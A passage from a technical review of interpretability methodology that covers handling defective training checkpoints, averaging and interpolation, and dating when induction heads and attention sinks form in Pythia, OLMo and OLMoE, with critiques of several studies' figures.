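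Downloading a suspect checkpoint again tests for errors on the researcher's side, but a defective upload will give the same wrong weights every time. A copy in the developers' original training format is a better test because it can expose errors made while converting or uploading the public version. In sert121's thread *Olmo-7B missing checkpoints (model revision) + incompatible with vllm*, one reply estimated that converting an original OLMo checkpoint takes five to ten minutes once the file is on the user's machine.

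EleutherAI also publishes Pythia 1B checkpoints in their original format, and converting step 116,000 from these would be worth trying. If the converted checkpoint lay between the neighbouring saves, it could replace the bad file. However, the original-format copy might contain the same foreign state, and Wang and colleagues judged that users could not repair the defect.

### Dropping, masking and filling gaps

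If no good copy exists, the treatment depends on what the study measures. Here are the main options for the invented series above, placed on part of the OLMo grid. The true value at step 150,000 is 12.

| Treatment | 50,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 | 250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 10 | 11 | 90 | 13 | 14 |
| Drop or mask the save | 10 | 11 | missing | 13 | 14 |
| Average the two neighbours | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
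| Interpolate in log steps | 10 | 11 | 12.2 | 13 | 14 |
| Running median of three | 10 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Running mean of three | 10 | 37 | 38 | 39 | 14 |

Dropping a save and masking it give the same plot of a simple statistic, but they give different results when the statistic is a change between saves. Dropping step 150,000 makes software that subtracts consecutive entries treat the change from step 100,000 to step 200,000 as a single interval, though it is twice as long as the others. Wang and colleagues needed a mask because it keeps the empty position and marks both changes that involve it as missing.

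A running median replaces each value with the middle value among it and its neighbours. This limits the effect of an isolated outlier without anyone having to identify it. But it erases a real event that appears in only one save, and it can fail if two neighbouring saves are bad. It can also alter good values, as at step 200,000 in the table. A running mean handles isolated outliers worse because it spreads the bad value over three points.

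The neighbour average assumes that the statistic changes at a constant rate and that the missing step is halfway between its neighbours. The second assumption often fails on uneven grids. In Guo and colleagues' grid, step 10,000 comes between steps 9,500 and 25,000, whose midpoint is step 17,250. Linear interpolation corrects for this by giving step 9,500 about 97% of the weight.

For step 150,000, the midpoint is right, and the average is exact for a statistic that grows linearly, as the first token's residual norm does. If the statistic instead follows *a* + *b* ln *t*, where *t* is the step, then:

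- The average of its values at steps 100,000 and 200,000 is *a* + *b* ln √(100,000 × 200,000), which is the value at step 141,421.
- The true value at step 150,000 is higher by *b* ln(150,000 / 141,421), or 0.059*b*.
- The whole change from step 100,000 to step 200,000 is *b* ln 2, or 0.693*b*, so the error is about 8.5% of that change.

Interpolating in log steps removes the error. On a logarithmic scale, step 150,000 is ln 1.5 / ln 2, or 58.5%, of the way from 100,000 to 200,000, so the later value gets a weight of 0.585 and the earlier one 0.415. If the statistic changed linearly with the step number, these weights would overshoot by 8.5% of the change between the two checkpoints. The choice between linear and log interpolation should depend on the shape of the curve at the good checkpoints.

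Using closer neighbouring checkpoints matters more than choosing the right formula. With checkpoints at steps 149,000 and 151,000, the plain average of a logarithmic curve would be off by only about 0.00002*b*.

None of these formulas can reconstruct an abrupt change. If a share is 7.4% at one save and 70.3% at the next good one (the next section discusses this jump), the average is 38.9%, which nobody measured. The share may have stayed near 7.4% for most of the gap or reached 70% almost immediately. Interpolating in log steps would give a different value with the same problem. The plot should leave the gap empty, and the formation interval should run from the last good save before the jump to the first good one after it.

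### Averaging weights creates a different model

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints creates a new model whose statistics can differ from those of every checkpoint used, whereas averaging statistics combines measurements of existing checkpoints.

The perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have length 1, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has length 0.71. Neighbouring checkpoints late in a run usually point in much more similar directions, so averaging them loses less length. If two unit vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.99, their average has length 0.997.

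Averaging can change the attention logits even without this loss of length, because the logits depend on the product of query and key weights. Suppose a head has one query weight and one key weight, which are 2 and 1 in one checkpoint and 1 and 2 in another. The product is 2 in both checkpoints, but averaging the weights gives 1.5 and 1.5, and their product is 2.25.

Averaging the weights of the checkpoints before and after a defective one would not recover the model it should have contained. Averaging weights from unrelated runs is even riskier, because a head that copies earlier tokens in one run may occupy the same position as a sink head in another.

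Some official releases are averages of this kind, though from runs with a shared history. As Ai2 explains in its model card for OLMo 2 1B, the final stage of training differed between sizes:

| OLMo 2 size | Final-stage runs | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | One run of 50 billion tokens, plus two exploratory runs | The single run |
| 7B | Three runs of 50 billion tokens | Average of three |
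| 13B | Three of 100 billion and one of 300 billion | Average of four |
| 32B | Three of 100 billion and one of 300 billion | Average of four |

In reply to a question from the user Neelectric, Ai2 confirmed that the three runs started from the same checkpoint at the end of stage 1. Attention heads therefore probably keep the same positions across the runs, which makes averaging safer than it would be for unrelated models. But the averaged model isn't a later point in any of the three runs, because none of them reached it through training.

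Averaging can make training seem to go backwards. Suppose each of three runs moves its weights 3 units from the shared starting point, in three perpendicular directions. Their average is only 1.7 units from the start. A plot of distance from the start that followed one run and ended with the released model would rise to 3 and then fall to 1.7, although no run had moved back toward the start.

To follow OLMo 2 7B to the end of training, a researcher should plot the three runs as separate branches and the released model as a separate point. Ai2 labels the checkpoints from these runs with "stage2" and an ingredient number, which distinguishes the branches. The early OLMo 2 1B checkpoints that Ai2 retrained also belong on a separate branch.

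### Averaging several saves to reduce noise

Averaging over several checkpoints can also help when every file is sound. Benchmark scores fluctuate between saves, so an average can give a better estimate of a model's performance. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured this benefit. In the last 30 checkpoints of a 1B training run, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, spanned 1.7 percentage points.

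They tested whether averaging the scores of a model's last few checkpoints, rather than their weights, helps developers choose training data. For 25 datasets, they ranked models with 60 million parameters by benchmark score and checked whether models with about a billion parameters ranked the same way. The figures below use an average score over 30 tasks.

| Models with scores averaged over final checkpoints | Pairs of datasets ranked the same way |
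|---|---|
| None | 68.9% |
| Small models only | 70.7% |
| Large models only | 69.5% |
| Both | 71.3% |

The gain of 2.4 percentage points amounts to about seven more correct choices in the 300 possible pairs of datasets. The effect varied by task. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likely continuation of a passage, the share of dataset pairs judged correctly rose from 92.4% to 94.0%. On SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations, it fell from 79.9% to 79.0%.

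In a second test, Heineman and colleagues used smaller models to predict the performance of OLMo 2 13B. Averaging the smaller models' scores reduced the error on the 30-task average from 1.03% to 0.86% and helped on 20 of the 30 tasks. The error fell from 7.46% to 3.85% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but rose from 7.71% to 8.85% on the programming benchmark HumanEval.

These experiments measured benchmark scores, so they do not establish the same gains for attention weights or activation norms. Averaging can still reduce error in those statistics, but it helps less when errors are correlated across checkpoints. If each checkpoint's error is independent with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average of five checkpoints has an error with a standard deviation of 0.022. If the errors of any two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.5, that figure is 0.039. Correlated errors are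 plausible because each checkpoint is trained from the one before.

Averaging across checkpoints also cannot remove an error they all share. If a study uses the same sample of texts at every checkpoint, and that sample happens to contain many full stops, this will affect every measurement. Correcting the error requires more texts.

The statistic must also stay nearly constant across the averaged saves. Suppose a head's sink strength rises by 0.01 per save. An average of the latest five saves lags 0.02 behind the current value, which is reasonable given that averaging reduces the noise from 0.05 to 0.022. If the sink strength rises by 0.05 per save, the lag is 0.10, and the average is less accurate than a single measurement.

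Placing the average at the middle of the five saves removes the lag when the statistic follows a straight line, but it still blurs a sudden change. If a head switches from 0 to 1 in the gap between two saves, the centred average rises through 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to 1, so a change that took less than one gap appears to take five.

Heineman and colleagues also smoothed scores during training with an exponential moving average, which combines each new score with the previous smoothed value. At almost every training step, this made it easier to predict which of two models would finish ahead. But smoothing also makes changes appear later than they happened. If each new measurement gets a weight of 0.2, the smoothed curve eventually runs four saves behind a steady rise. A study that dates when an attention sink or induction head forms should therefore use the unsmoothed values, and use averages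 only for levels that have settled.

### What a paper should disclose

A paper should identify the exact files it used by recording the repository's version identifier and the digest of each weight file, because names and labels can change meaning. Pythia Paths reports that the repositories named pythia-14m and pythia-31m held models trained on the deduplicated Pile until late February 2026 and have held the standard-Pile models since then, so two researchers could download different models under the same name.

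For every checkpoint left out or replaced, the paper should give the step, the original values, the tests that led to the decision and how the checkpoint was handled. If it uses an average or interpolation, it should list the checkpoints used and the weight given to each, and mark the point as estimated on the plot. Guo and colleagues disclosed the step, their suspected cause and the general remedy. A reader would also need the original values and the steps they averaged to judge how large the outlier was and redo the replacement. Wang and colleagues listed every combination of checkpoint and prediction distance they masked, so another researcher can apply the same mask.

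Researchers should apply the same rule for excluding checkpoints to the whole run, and ideally choose it before they look at the main result. Otherwise they may look for defects only in the checkpoints that contradict their hypothesis. If putting back a doubtful checkpoint changes a conclusion, the paper should include both versions. It should also describe any smoothing, including the number of checkpoints in each average, and report whether the final release is an average of several runs.

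## Dating when attention heads take on a function

### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

The best-known dating of an attention mechanism comes from Olsson and colleagues, who followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads formed early in every model with more than one layer, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The models became much better at using long contexts over the same period.

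Olsson and colleagues identified the heads with a prefix-matching score, which measures how strongly a head shows the induction attention pattern on repeated random tokens. They measured in-context learning as the average loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the 50th. A model that uses earlier context should predict the later token better. The loss on the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15 before the window and by about 0.4 after it, and the difference then stayed at that level for models of very different sizes. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

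The training loss also has a bump in this window, where it briefly falls more steeply than before or after. Much of the change is in how well the models predict repeated text. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models that had passed the bump were better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared. They were worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head would cause both changes.

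The timing alone can't establish that induction heads cause in-context learning. Models might learn at this point to combine heads from different layers, which would make induction heads and several other mechanisms possible at once. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that an induction head would need only one layer instead of the usual two. They let each head mix every token's key with the key before it:

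new key at position *j* = *s* × (key at *j*) + (1 − *s*) × (key at *j* − 1)

Here *s* is a learned number between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual. Ablation gave stronger evidence. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the window to the end of training.

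"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" has no ablations for its largest models, and only about 15 checkpoints of each. A steady gap of 0.4 nats between the loss on the 50th token and the loss on the 500th also doesn't mean that the same heads produce it throughout training. The loss on the 50th token keeps falling, so maintaining the gap may require new mechanisms.

### From a score to a formation interval

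To date a head, a researcher needs a score, a threshold and checkpoints on both sides of the change. Xu used 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens. Each sequence contains a pair A B and ends with a second A, and the score is the selectivity of the attention that a head gives from the final A to B. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, a companion paper on method, defines it as:

selectivity = (attention to the target positions) / (1 / (*T* − *k*))

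*T* is the number of tokens and *k* the number of target positions. With one target among 256 tokens, this ratio cannot exceed 255. Yet Xu reports a sink head at 585 and previous-token heads in the millions, so the calculations must have used a different baseline. Dividing by the average attention that the other positions actually received would allow such values:

| Attention to the target | Selectivity by the printed formula | Selectivity against the other positions' average |
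|---|---|---|
| 0.004 (uniform) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 26 | 28 |
| 0.2 | 51 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 128 | 255 |
| 0.99 | 252 | 25,245 |

The choice of method matters little near the thresholds Xu used, but a lot at the top of the scale. With the second method, selectivity falls a hundredfold when attention drops from 0.99 to 0.5.

Xu assigns a head to the pattern with the highest selectivity, if that selectivity is at least 30, and counts the head as part of the induction circuit if it is at least 50. The value of 50 came from Pythia 410M, where removing every head above it reduced accuracy at predicting B to zero. In three larger models, the heads above 50 accounted for 94% to 100% of the accuracy that ablation could remove. But there was little accuracy to remove, since the intact models predicted B correctly on only 4.05%, 1.00% (20 of 2,000) and 4.80% of sequences.

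A threshold should also be higher than the scores heads get by chance. Xu estimated these scores by measuring attention to a random position instead of B, 500 times per checkpoint. The 99th percentile of this null distribution stayed between 1.45 and 2.08 at five checkpoints of Pythia 1B, so a single threshold can serve for the whole run. If none of the model's 128 heads preferred B, about one should exceed the 99th percentile by chance. At step 1,000, 20 heads exceeded it, and between 33 and 43 did at later checkpoints.

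The largest random score was much less stable, ranging from 7 to 768 and exceeding 50 at four of the five checkpoints. Xu attributes these cases to heads that put most of their attention on one position, which happened to be the random target. Varying the positions of A and B across sequences and averaging the results guards against this.

The last step is to report the whole interval in which the head could have formed, not only its end. The strongest induction head in the finished Pythia 1B model is L4H4 (layer 4, head 4, counting from zero). Its induction selectivity was 3.9 at 1.07 billion tokens and 172 at the next checkpoint measured, at 6.3 billion. Xu dates the head to 6.3 billion tokens, but it could have formed at any point between the two checkpoints.

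Xu's null test narrows this range for at least one head because it included step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens), where the highest induction selectivity in the model was already 125. The first induction head in Pythia 1B therefore formed between 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens, somewhat before the window Olsson and colleagues found in their models.

Intervals between checkpoints also limit claims about which of two changes came first, and by how much. Xu looked for an early sign of induction in the effective rank of each head's output, which the paper calls the participation ratio. For L4H4 it rose from 2.6 at 0.13 billion tokens to 27 at 0.54 billion, and Xu concludes that this rise preceded selectivity by a factor of about 12 in token count. Given both intervals, the factor could be anywhere from 2 to 47. The rise was also not specific to induction. At 0.54 billion tokens L4H4 gave B only a fifth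 of the baseline attention, and Xu notes that a high rank indicates specialized computation in general.

A researcher who counts heads at each checkpoint can date the change to the point where the count passes halfway between its early and late levels. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) applies this rule to retrieval heads, which find relevant information elsewhere in the context, at 45 checkpoints of OLMo 2. The count stayed near 100 until about 2 trillion tokens and then rose to between 300 and 449, which dates the change to step 480,000. A brief dip near step 700,000 does not affect this date. The rule can't be used while training is still under way, because it requires the late level. The checkpoints are also about 86 billion tokens apart on average, so the rise may have been less abrupt than it looks.

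### Induction heads and sinks in three models

Xu applied the same screen to Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 64 alternative feed-forward networks and sends each token through eight of them, so only about 1 billion of its 7 billion weights are active at a time. Written as intervals, in billions of tokens, the main dates are:

| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
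|---|---|---|---|
| Three induction heads | 1.07 to 6.3 | 10 to 23 | By 20 |
| A tenth of all heads are sinks | 1.07 to 6.3 | 117 to 264 | 20 to 41 |
| Half of all heads are sinks | 80 to 300 | 117 to 264 | 104 to 419 |

OLMoE's induction heads have no lower limit because its first published checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already has them.

Xu concludes that in OLMo and OLMoE, attention sinks formed 10 to 20 times later than induction heads. The figures come from dividing 264 by 23 and 419 by 20. These ratios compare when the 128th sink head appeared, which is half of each model's 256 heads, with when the third induction head appeared.

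Requiring three heads of each kind changes the result, and only OLMo then shows a clear order. It had no sink heads at 52 billion tokens and 19 at 117 billion, so its sinks appeared at between 2.3 and 11.7 times the token count at which its induction heads did. OLMoE had about nine sink heads at 20 billion tokens, so both mechanisms were present at its first checkpoint and their order is unknown. In Pythia, both appeared in the same interval. The evidence that the two form separately therefore comes from one model. In all three models, sinks kept spreading to new heads long after induction heads had formed.

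Milestones based on percentages can also depend on a single head. Xu gives 80 billion tokens as the date when 30% of Pythia's heads had become sinks. At 21 billion tokens, 38 of the 128 heads, or 29.7%, were already sinks. One more would have made the date 59 billion tokens earlier.

Xu dates previous-token heads in OLMo to 117 billion tokens, after the induction heads that depend on them. This order is possible because the milestone requires 30 previous-token heads, and an induction head can work with one.

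Sinks first appeared above the lowest layers rather than spreading up from them. In Pythia, whose layers are numbered 0 to 15, the first 14 sink heads were in layers 6 to 8 and 10 to 14. Layer 4 had none at that checkpoint, but seven of its eight heads were sinks by the next one. OLMoE's first sinks were in layers 7 to 10, 12 and 13. A theory of sinks would have to explain why layers 0 and 1 had no sink heads in any of the three models at any checkpoint.

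OLMo fits this pattern less well, and Xu's account of it is inconsistent. Xu reports in the text that the first sink appeared in layer 4 at 10 billion tokens, but the tables show no sinks in any layer at 23 or 52 billion. Xu also reports that no head ever stopped being a sink, so the layer 4 sink cannot have disappeared in between. In the tables, OLMo's first sinks appear at 117 billion tokens in layers 3, 4 and 5, which are nearer the bottom of the model than the middle. Xu also writes that layer 2 acquired sinks after 26 times as many tokens as layer 4, but that ratio depends on the doubtful 10 billion figure. The ratio is at most about 5 according to the tables.

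The number of measurements is also unclear. Xu describes ten checkpoints for each model, or 30 in all, but lists only 26 (nine for Pythia, nine for OLMo and eight for OLMoE). The table for L4H4 has ten Pythia checkpoints, and the text cites an OLMoE checkpoint at step 600,000 that is missing from the list. These gaps do not invalidate the main dates, but anyone repeating the study would need the full list to know where each interval begins.

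### Whether OLMo's sinks appeared suddenly

The share of sink heads in OLMo rose from 7.4% to 70.3% between 117 and 264 billion tokens. Xu calls this a sharp phase transition between adjacent published checkpoints and contrasts it with the gradual increases in Pythia and OLMoE.

Xu selected no checkpoints between the two at steps 56,000 and 126,000. According to Ai2's model card, there is a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps, which would put 69 between them, and the card gives a command for listing the ones available. Repeatedly halving the interval would locate the step at which the share passed 50% to within 1,000 steps after seven measurements. This works because sink heads in these models did not revert. Without those measurements, interpolation cannot show whether the rise took 1,000 steps or 70,000.

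Whether OLMo's rise was unusually fast also depends on the time axis. The table gives each model's fastest average rise on a logarithmic and on a linear axis, calculated between checkpoints whose sink share Xu reports:

| Model | Fastest rise per doubling of tokens | Fastest rise per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 11 points (6.3 to 21 billion) | 2.1 points (1.07 to 6.3 billion) |
| OLMo 1B | 54 points (117 to 264 billion) | 0.43 points (117 to 264 billion) |
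| OLMoE 1B-7B | 19 points (419 to 838 billion) | 0.46 points (20 to 104 billion) |

OLMo's curve is almost three times as steep as OLMoE's on a logarithmic axis, like the one Xu used. The two are about equally steep on a linear axis, where Pythia's curve is the steepest. OLMo's sinks spread late and to many heads, but these data don't show that they spread abruptly.

Xu attributes the difference between OLMo and OLMoE to architecture, assuming that both were trained on the same data, but Ai2's model card lists a different dataset for OLMo. Even with more closely spaced checkpoints, a steep aggregate curve would not show whether individual heads changed abruptly. Only a separate curve for each head can show that.

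### Early induction heads that lose the pattern

Xu screened every head again at each checkpoint and found some that were induction heads early in training but not at the end. The Jaccard index of the early and final sets, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE.

These similar values come from different histories. Xu's figures for Pythia fit five early induction heads and three final ones, with two in common, which gives 2/6. Two of the three final heads were therefore present early, and three other early heads later lost the pattern. OLMoE's figures fit five early heads and four final ones, with two in common, which gives 2/7. In OLMo, one early head persisted and two others joined it, which gives 1/3. That is the highest index possible for sets of one and three heads, so the low value doesn't reflect any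 loss.

The date of OLMo's first induction head is uncertain. Xu dates it to about 10 billion tokens when describing turnover, but another table shows one of the final three heads above the threshold at 2 billion tokens and two at 10 billion. A Jaccard index of 0.33 fits the earlier date.

Some of the lost heads had been among the strongest. OLMoE's two leading induction heads at 20 billion tokens, with selectivities of 165 and 156, ended at 3 and 1. To find out whether such heads still mattered, Xu zeroed their outputs and measured the change in accuracy at predicting B. For comparison, Xu removed the same number of random heads from the same layers, repeating this for four to eight random selections. The *z* value is the difference between the result and the average random result, measured in standard deviations of the random results. A strongly negative value means that removing the heads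 reduced accuracy more than removing random ones.

| Heads removed | Change in accuracy when the heads first formed | Change at the end of training | *z* at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: three early induction heads that became sinks | −10.2 points | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Pythia: final induction heads | Not reported | −3.8 | −2.9 |
| OLMoE: early induction heads that lost the pattern | −10.3 | −4.0 | Below 0 |
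| OLMoE: one of these, L6H1, now a duplicate-token head | Not reported | −3.1 | −5.5 |
| OLMoE: another, L10H2, now a sink | Not reported | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| OLMoE: induction heads that joined later | −1.7 | −4.3 | Below 0 |
| OLMoE: L3H15, a duplicate-token head throughout | Not reported | −3.2 | −5.6 |

Xu concludes that a head's later importance depends on what it turned into. Heads that became sinks no longer contributed to induction, while L6H1, which now attends from the second A to the first, still did. The comparison within OLMoE is useful because it holds the model and its data constant, but it compares only two heads. The standard deviations used to compute the *z* values are also rough, because they come from only four to eight random selections.

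The result for L3H15 shows that a screen based on attention to B can miss heads that the task depends on. This head's attention to B did not exceed the baseline at any checkpoint, yet removing the head cut the model's 4.8% accuracy by two thirds. Xu explains this by treating duplicate detection as a step in the induction mechanism. The mechanism that Olsson and colleagues describe uses a previous-token head for that step, so L3H15 may contribute by another route. For example, it could pass on the position of the first A, and a later head could then attend to the next position.

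Duplicate-token heads also appear to be important in another model family, where they support two behaviours learned at different times. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested OLMo 2 on prompts where labels recur, so the model should give one, and prompts where labels occur only once, so it should not. At 21 billion tokens, the 1B model's preference for a label when labels recurred was +0.11, and removing 16 duplicate-token heads changed it to −1.96. The model learned to withhold labels much later, between 315 and 839 billion tokens. This also depended on the duplicate-token heads, and removing them from the finished model raised the share of wrongly given labels from 17% to 73%.

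According to Xu, the induction function stays stable while the heads that carry it out change. But the ablation figures suggest the function weakened, at least on this test. Removing a group of heads cannot lower accuracy by more than the intact model's score, so Pythia must have scored at least 10.2% when the heads first formed, compared with 4.05% at the end. OLMoE's accuracy fell from at least 10.3% to 4.8%. A fair account of turnover should plot the intact model's accuracy at every checkpoint, because heads may lose a pattern that the model has come to use less.

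### Tracing final heads back or screening afresh

A researcher can choose heads in the finished model and trace them back through earlier checkpoints, or search all the heads again at each checkpoint. Tracing back takes less compute and gives a continuous curve for each chosen head, but it misses heads that had lost their function by the last checkpoint.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, traced heads back to explain why Pythia models do worse than chance on the indirect object task early in training. At the low point, a model given the sentence about Mary and John prefers "John", the repeated name. In the finished 160M model, the head that contributes most to lowering the repeated name's score is L8H9. It attends from the end of the sentence to the second "John" and writes a vector that makes "John" less likely. The checkpoints show when it began to do this:

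| Checkpoint of Pythia 160M | Attention to the repeated name | Direct effect on that name's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 (low point) | 0.009 | −0.03 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.34 |
| End of training | 0.934 | −6.22 |

By step 3,000 the attention was within a tenth of its final value, but the effect on the output had reached only about a fifth of its final strength. Dating the function by attention would therefore put it too early. In the 410M model the two measures later moved in opposite directions. Attention rose from 0.062 at its low point to 0.722 at the next checkpoint, then fell to 0.336 by the end, while the effect on the logit strengthened from −0.25 to −2.10 over that later period. Judged by attention alone, with a threshold of 0.5, this head would appear to have formed and then stopped working.

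To test whether the head's own learning mattered, Dahiya and Blondin copied its final weights into the model at step 2,000 and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy rose from 32% to 69%, and the preference for the correct name moved 35% of the way from its early value to its final one. Removing the head from the finished model weakened that preference by about 70%, but accuracy was still 78%, so other components contribute too.

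L8H9 was nearly inactive at the low point, so it cannot explain why the model preferred the wrong name. To explain that preference, Dahiya and Blondin had to search again at the early checkpoint. They used separate prompts to select heads that made the wrong answer more likely, then replaced those heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name. This moved the 160M model's preference towards the correct name by 0.80 logits. When they changed the name at its first mention, these heads promoted the new name instead, which identifies them as copying heads. Pythia learned to copy the repeated name before it learned to suppress it, so tracing only the final suppressing head would have missed the copying.

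The effect of an intervention can also change sign between checkpoints. Replacing the model's internal state at the second "John" increased the preference for the correct name by 0.95 at step 2,000 and reduced it by 4.12 at the end of training. An ablation on the finished model would therefore have given the wrong idea of what that state did earlier.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, rescreened all the heads at each checkpoint. They studied subject-verb agreement, as in "The keys to the cabinet are", in Pythia 1B and ten training runs of Pythia 410M. At step 512, every model got less than 2% of the sentence pairs right. By step 2,000, Pythia 1B got 99% right, and it finished training at 94.8%.

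Each head received two scores based on *G*, the average log ratio between the probabilities of the correct and the incorrect verb. Necessity is the share of *G* that disappears when the head's output is replaced by its average. Sufficiency measures how far the model shifts towards the other verb when the head's output comes from a sentence whose subject has the opposite grammatical number. In the finished Pythia 1B, *G* was 3.48. Replacing the output of head L13H7 with its average lowered *G* to 1.15, so the head's necessity was (3.48 − 1.15) / 3.48, or 67%. Swapping in its output from the other sentence lowered *G* to −1.25. A complete reversal would have given −3.48, so the head's sufficiency was (3.48 + 1.25) / (3.48 + 3.48), or 68%.

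Yao and colleagues ranked the heads by the lower of the two scores:

| Step of Pythia 1B | L15H2 | L15H7 | L13H7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48.4% | 42.5% | Not in the top five |
| 2,000 | 30.7% | 49.4% | Not in the top five |
| 5,000 | 24.2% | 51.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 18.0% | 42.8% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 15.1% | 24.5% | 41.1% |
| 143,000 | 14.2% | 3.9% | 67.1% |

L13H7 became the leading head between steps 8,000 and 18,000, although the model was already almost perfect at agreement at step 2,000. A researcher who traced L13H7 back from the end of training might wrongly conclude that the model learned agreement in that later interval. Pythia has nine published checkpoints between steps 8,000 and 18,000, which could show how gradual the change was.

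A similar change occurred in Pythia 410M, where the three leading heads at step 2,000 differed from the three at the end in all ten runs, and the top head changed in six. These scores also avoid a weakness of Xu's screen because they measure effects on the output rather than the presence of one attention pattern. However, they are specific to their task and require interventions on every head at every checkpoint.

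The neurons in the feed-forward blocks that detect the subject's number changed less than the heads did. Yao and colleagues counted how many of the top-ranked neurons were needed to reach 50% on both scores. In Pythia 1B, the number fell from about 555 at step 2,000 to 21 at step 18,000. It then rose to 41 at step 50,000, including 20 of the earlier 21. Many of the same neurons kept detecting plural subjects while the information moved from L15H7 to L13H7. Two of the 410M runs, which had loss spikes, were exceptions. Late in training, their sets grew from 12 neurons to 30 and from 35 to 255, and only one of the earlier neurons remained across the two sets.

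*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of Pythia, covered four tasks, including subject-verb agreement. According to Yao and colleagues' summary, a circuit's algorithm stays the same during training, though the circuit's size and components can change. The handover from L15H7 to L13H7 fits that description, because both heads carry the subject's number to where the model predicts the verb. In the dip on the indirect object task, however, the model went from copying a name to suppressing it, so the computation itself changed, not just the heads performing it. The two findings are compatible if algorithms become stable only once a model can do the task.

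## Testing why sinks and large activations form

In Pythia, the sink rate and the length of the first token's residual vector rose together around step 1,000. Checkpoints saved closer together could show which change came first, but the earlier change would not necessarily have caused the later one, because the rising learning rate might have caused both.

Researchers can test why sinks and large activations form in two ways. They can study a toy model simple enough to solve with equations, which gives a step-by-step mechanism that may not apply to language models. Or they can retrain a language model with one part of the training setup changed, such as the optimizer, and see whether sinks and large activations still appear. Retraining can show that the changed part matters without showing how. It can also mislead if the change harms learning, because a model may lack sinks simply because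 it has learned little, so a fair comparison needs models with similar losses.

### The Bigram-Backcopy task

Guo and colleagues built their toy model around an artificial task, Bigram-Backcopy, with a vocabulary of 64 tokens modelled on the characters in a small Shakespeare text. Each sequence opens with a start token. In the bigram part of the task, which covers most characters, the next character is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current one. Three characters, "t", "e" and the space, are triggers. The character after a trigger always copies the one before the trigger, so "ht" continues with "h".

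A transformer with one layer and one attention head learned this task almost perfectly in 10,000 steps of Adam. Its feed-forward block handled the bigrams and its head handled the copying. When the researchers zeroed the head's output, the model predicted bigrams as well as before but copied worse than chance. Zeroing the feed-forward block reduced bigram predictions almost to chance, while copying stayed well above chance.

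The head attended to the preceding character at a trigger. Everywhere else, its output wasn't needed, and it attended to the start token, which had the shortest value vector in the sequence. Guo and colleagues describe such a head as active on some tokens and dormant on others. They found a similar head in Llama 2 that is active on code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia articles.

Both kinds of prediction error were close to zero by step 1,000, but the logit on the start token kept rising after that, and the token's value norm kept falling.

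### Why the sink keeps growing

Guo and colleagues propose mutual reinforcement as the explanation. At a non-trigger character, the feed-forward block already makes the right prediction, so anything the attention head adds disturbs it. Training can reduce the disturbance by moving attention to a token with a small value vector, or by shrinking the value vector of the token that already gets attention. As a token's value vector shrinks, training favors moving more attention to it, which in turn favors shrinking the vector further.

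Their theorem describes each half of this loop with the other half held fixed. For the attention half, let *a* be the logit on the start token and let the other *M* tokens all have a logit of 0. Suppose the start token's value is harmless. The other tokens then receive a combined weight of *M* / (e^*a* + *M*), which is close to *M*e^(−*a*) when *a* is large, and the disturbance is proportional to this weight. The loss is at its minimum when there is no disturbance, so a small disturbance raises it by an amount proportional to the disturbance squared, or e^(−2*a*). The slope of the loss with respect to *a* has the same form, which gives the growth rate over training time *t*:

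1. d*a*/d*t* = *c*e^(−2*a*), where *c* is a constant.
2. Multiplying both sides by e^(2*a*) and integrating gives ½e^(2*a*) = *ct* + constant.
3. Solving for *a* gives *a* ≈ ½ ln *t* + constant once *t* is large.

Each tenfold increase in steps therefore adds ½ ln 10, or about 1.15, to the logit. The constant *c* shifts the curve up or down but doesn't change this gain. If a token can attend to the sink and 63 other tokens, and the sink's logit is 4, the sink gets 46% of the attention. Ten times as many steps would raise that to 73%, and a hundred times as many to 90%. The growth is slow because the remaining disturbance keeps shrinking, which weakens the pressure to remove it.

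For the value half, suppose the attention on the start token is large and fixed. In the toy model, the value vector has one entry for each of the *V* tokens in the vocabulary, and the model adds each entry to that token's output score. Adding the same number to every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the loss doesn't depend on the average of the entries. Training therefore removes only the differences between them.

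If the entries start as random numbers of typical size *σ*, the vector's initial norm is about *σ*√*V*. The average of *V* such numbers has a typical size of *σ*/√*V*, and a vector with *V* entries of that size has a norm of *σ*. The norm has therefore fallen by a factor of √*V*, which is 8 for a vocabulary of 64 tokens. This factor does not apply to a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, because its value vectors do not have one entry per vocabulary token.

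### What the theorem assumes

The proof depends on several simplifications:

- The feed-forward block already predicts every bigram perfectly, and the head already copies correctly after triggers.
- Only the start token's logits and value vector can change.
- Every sequence contains the same number of each character, and the loss leaves out the triggers.
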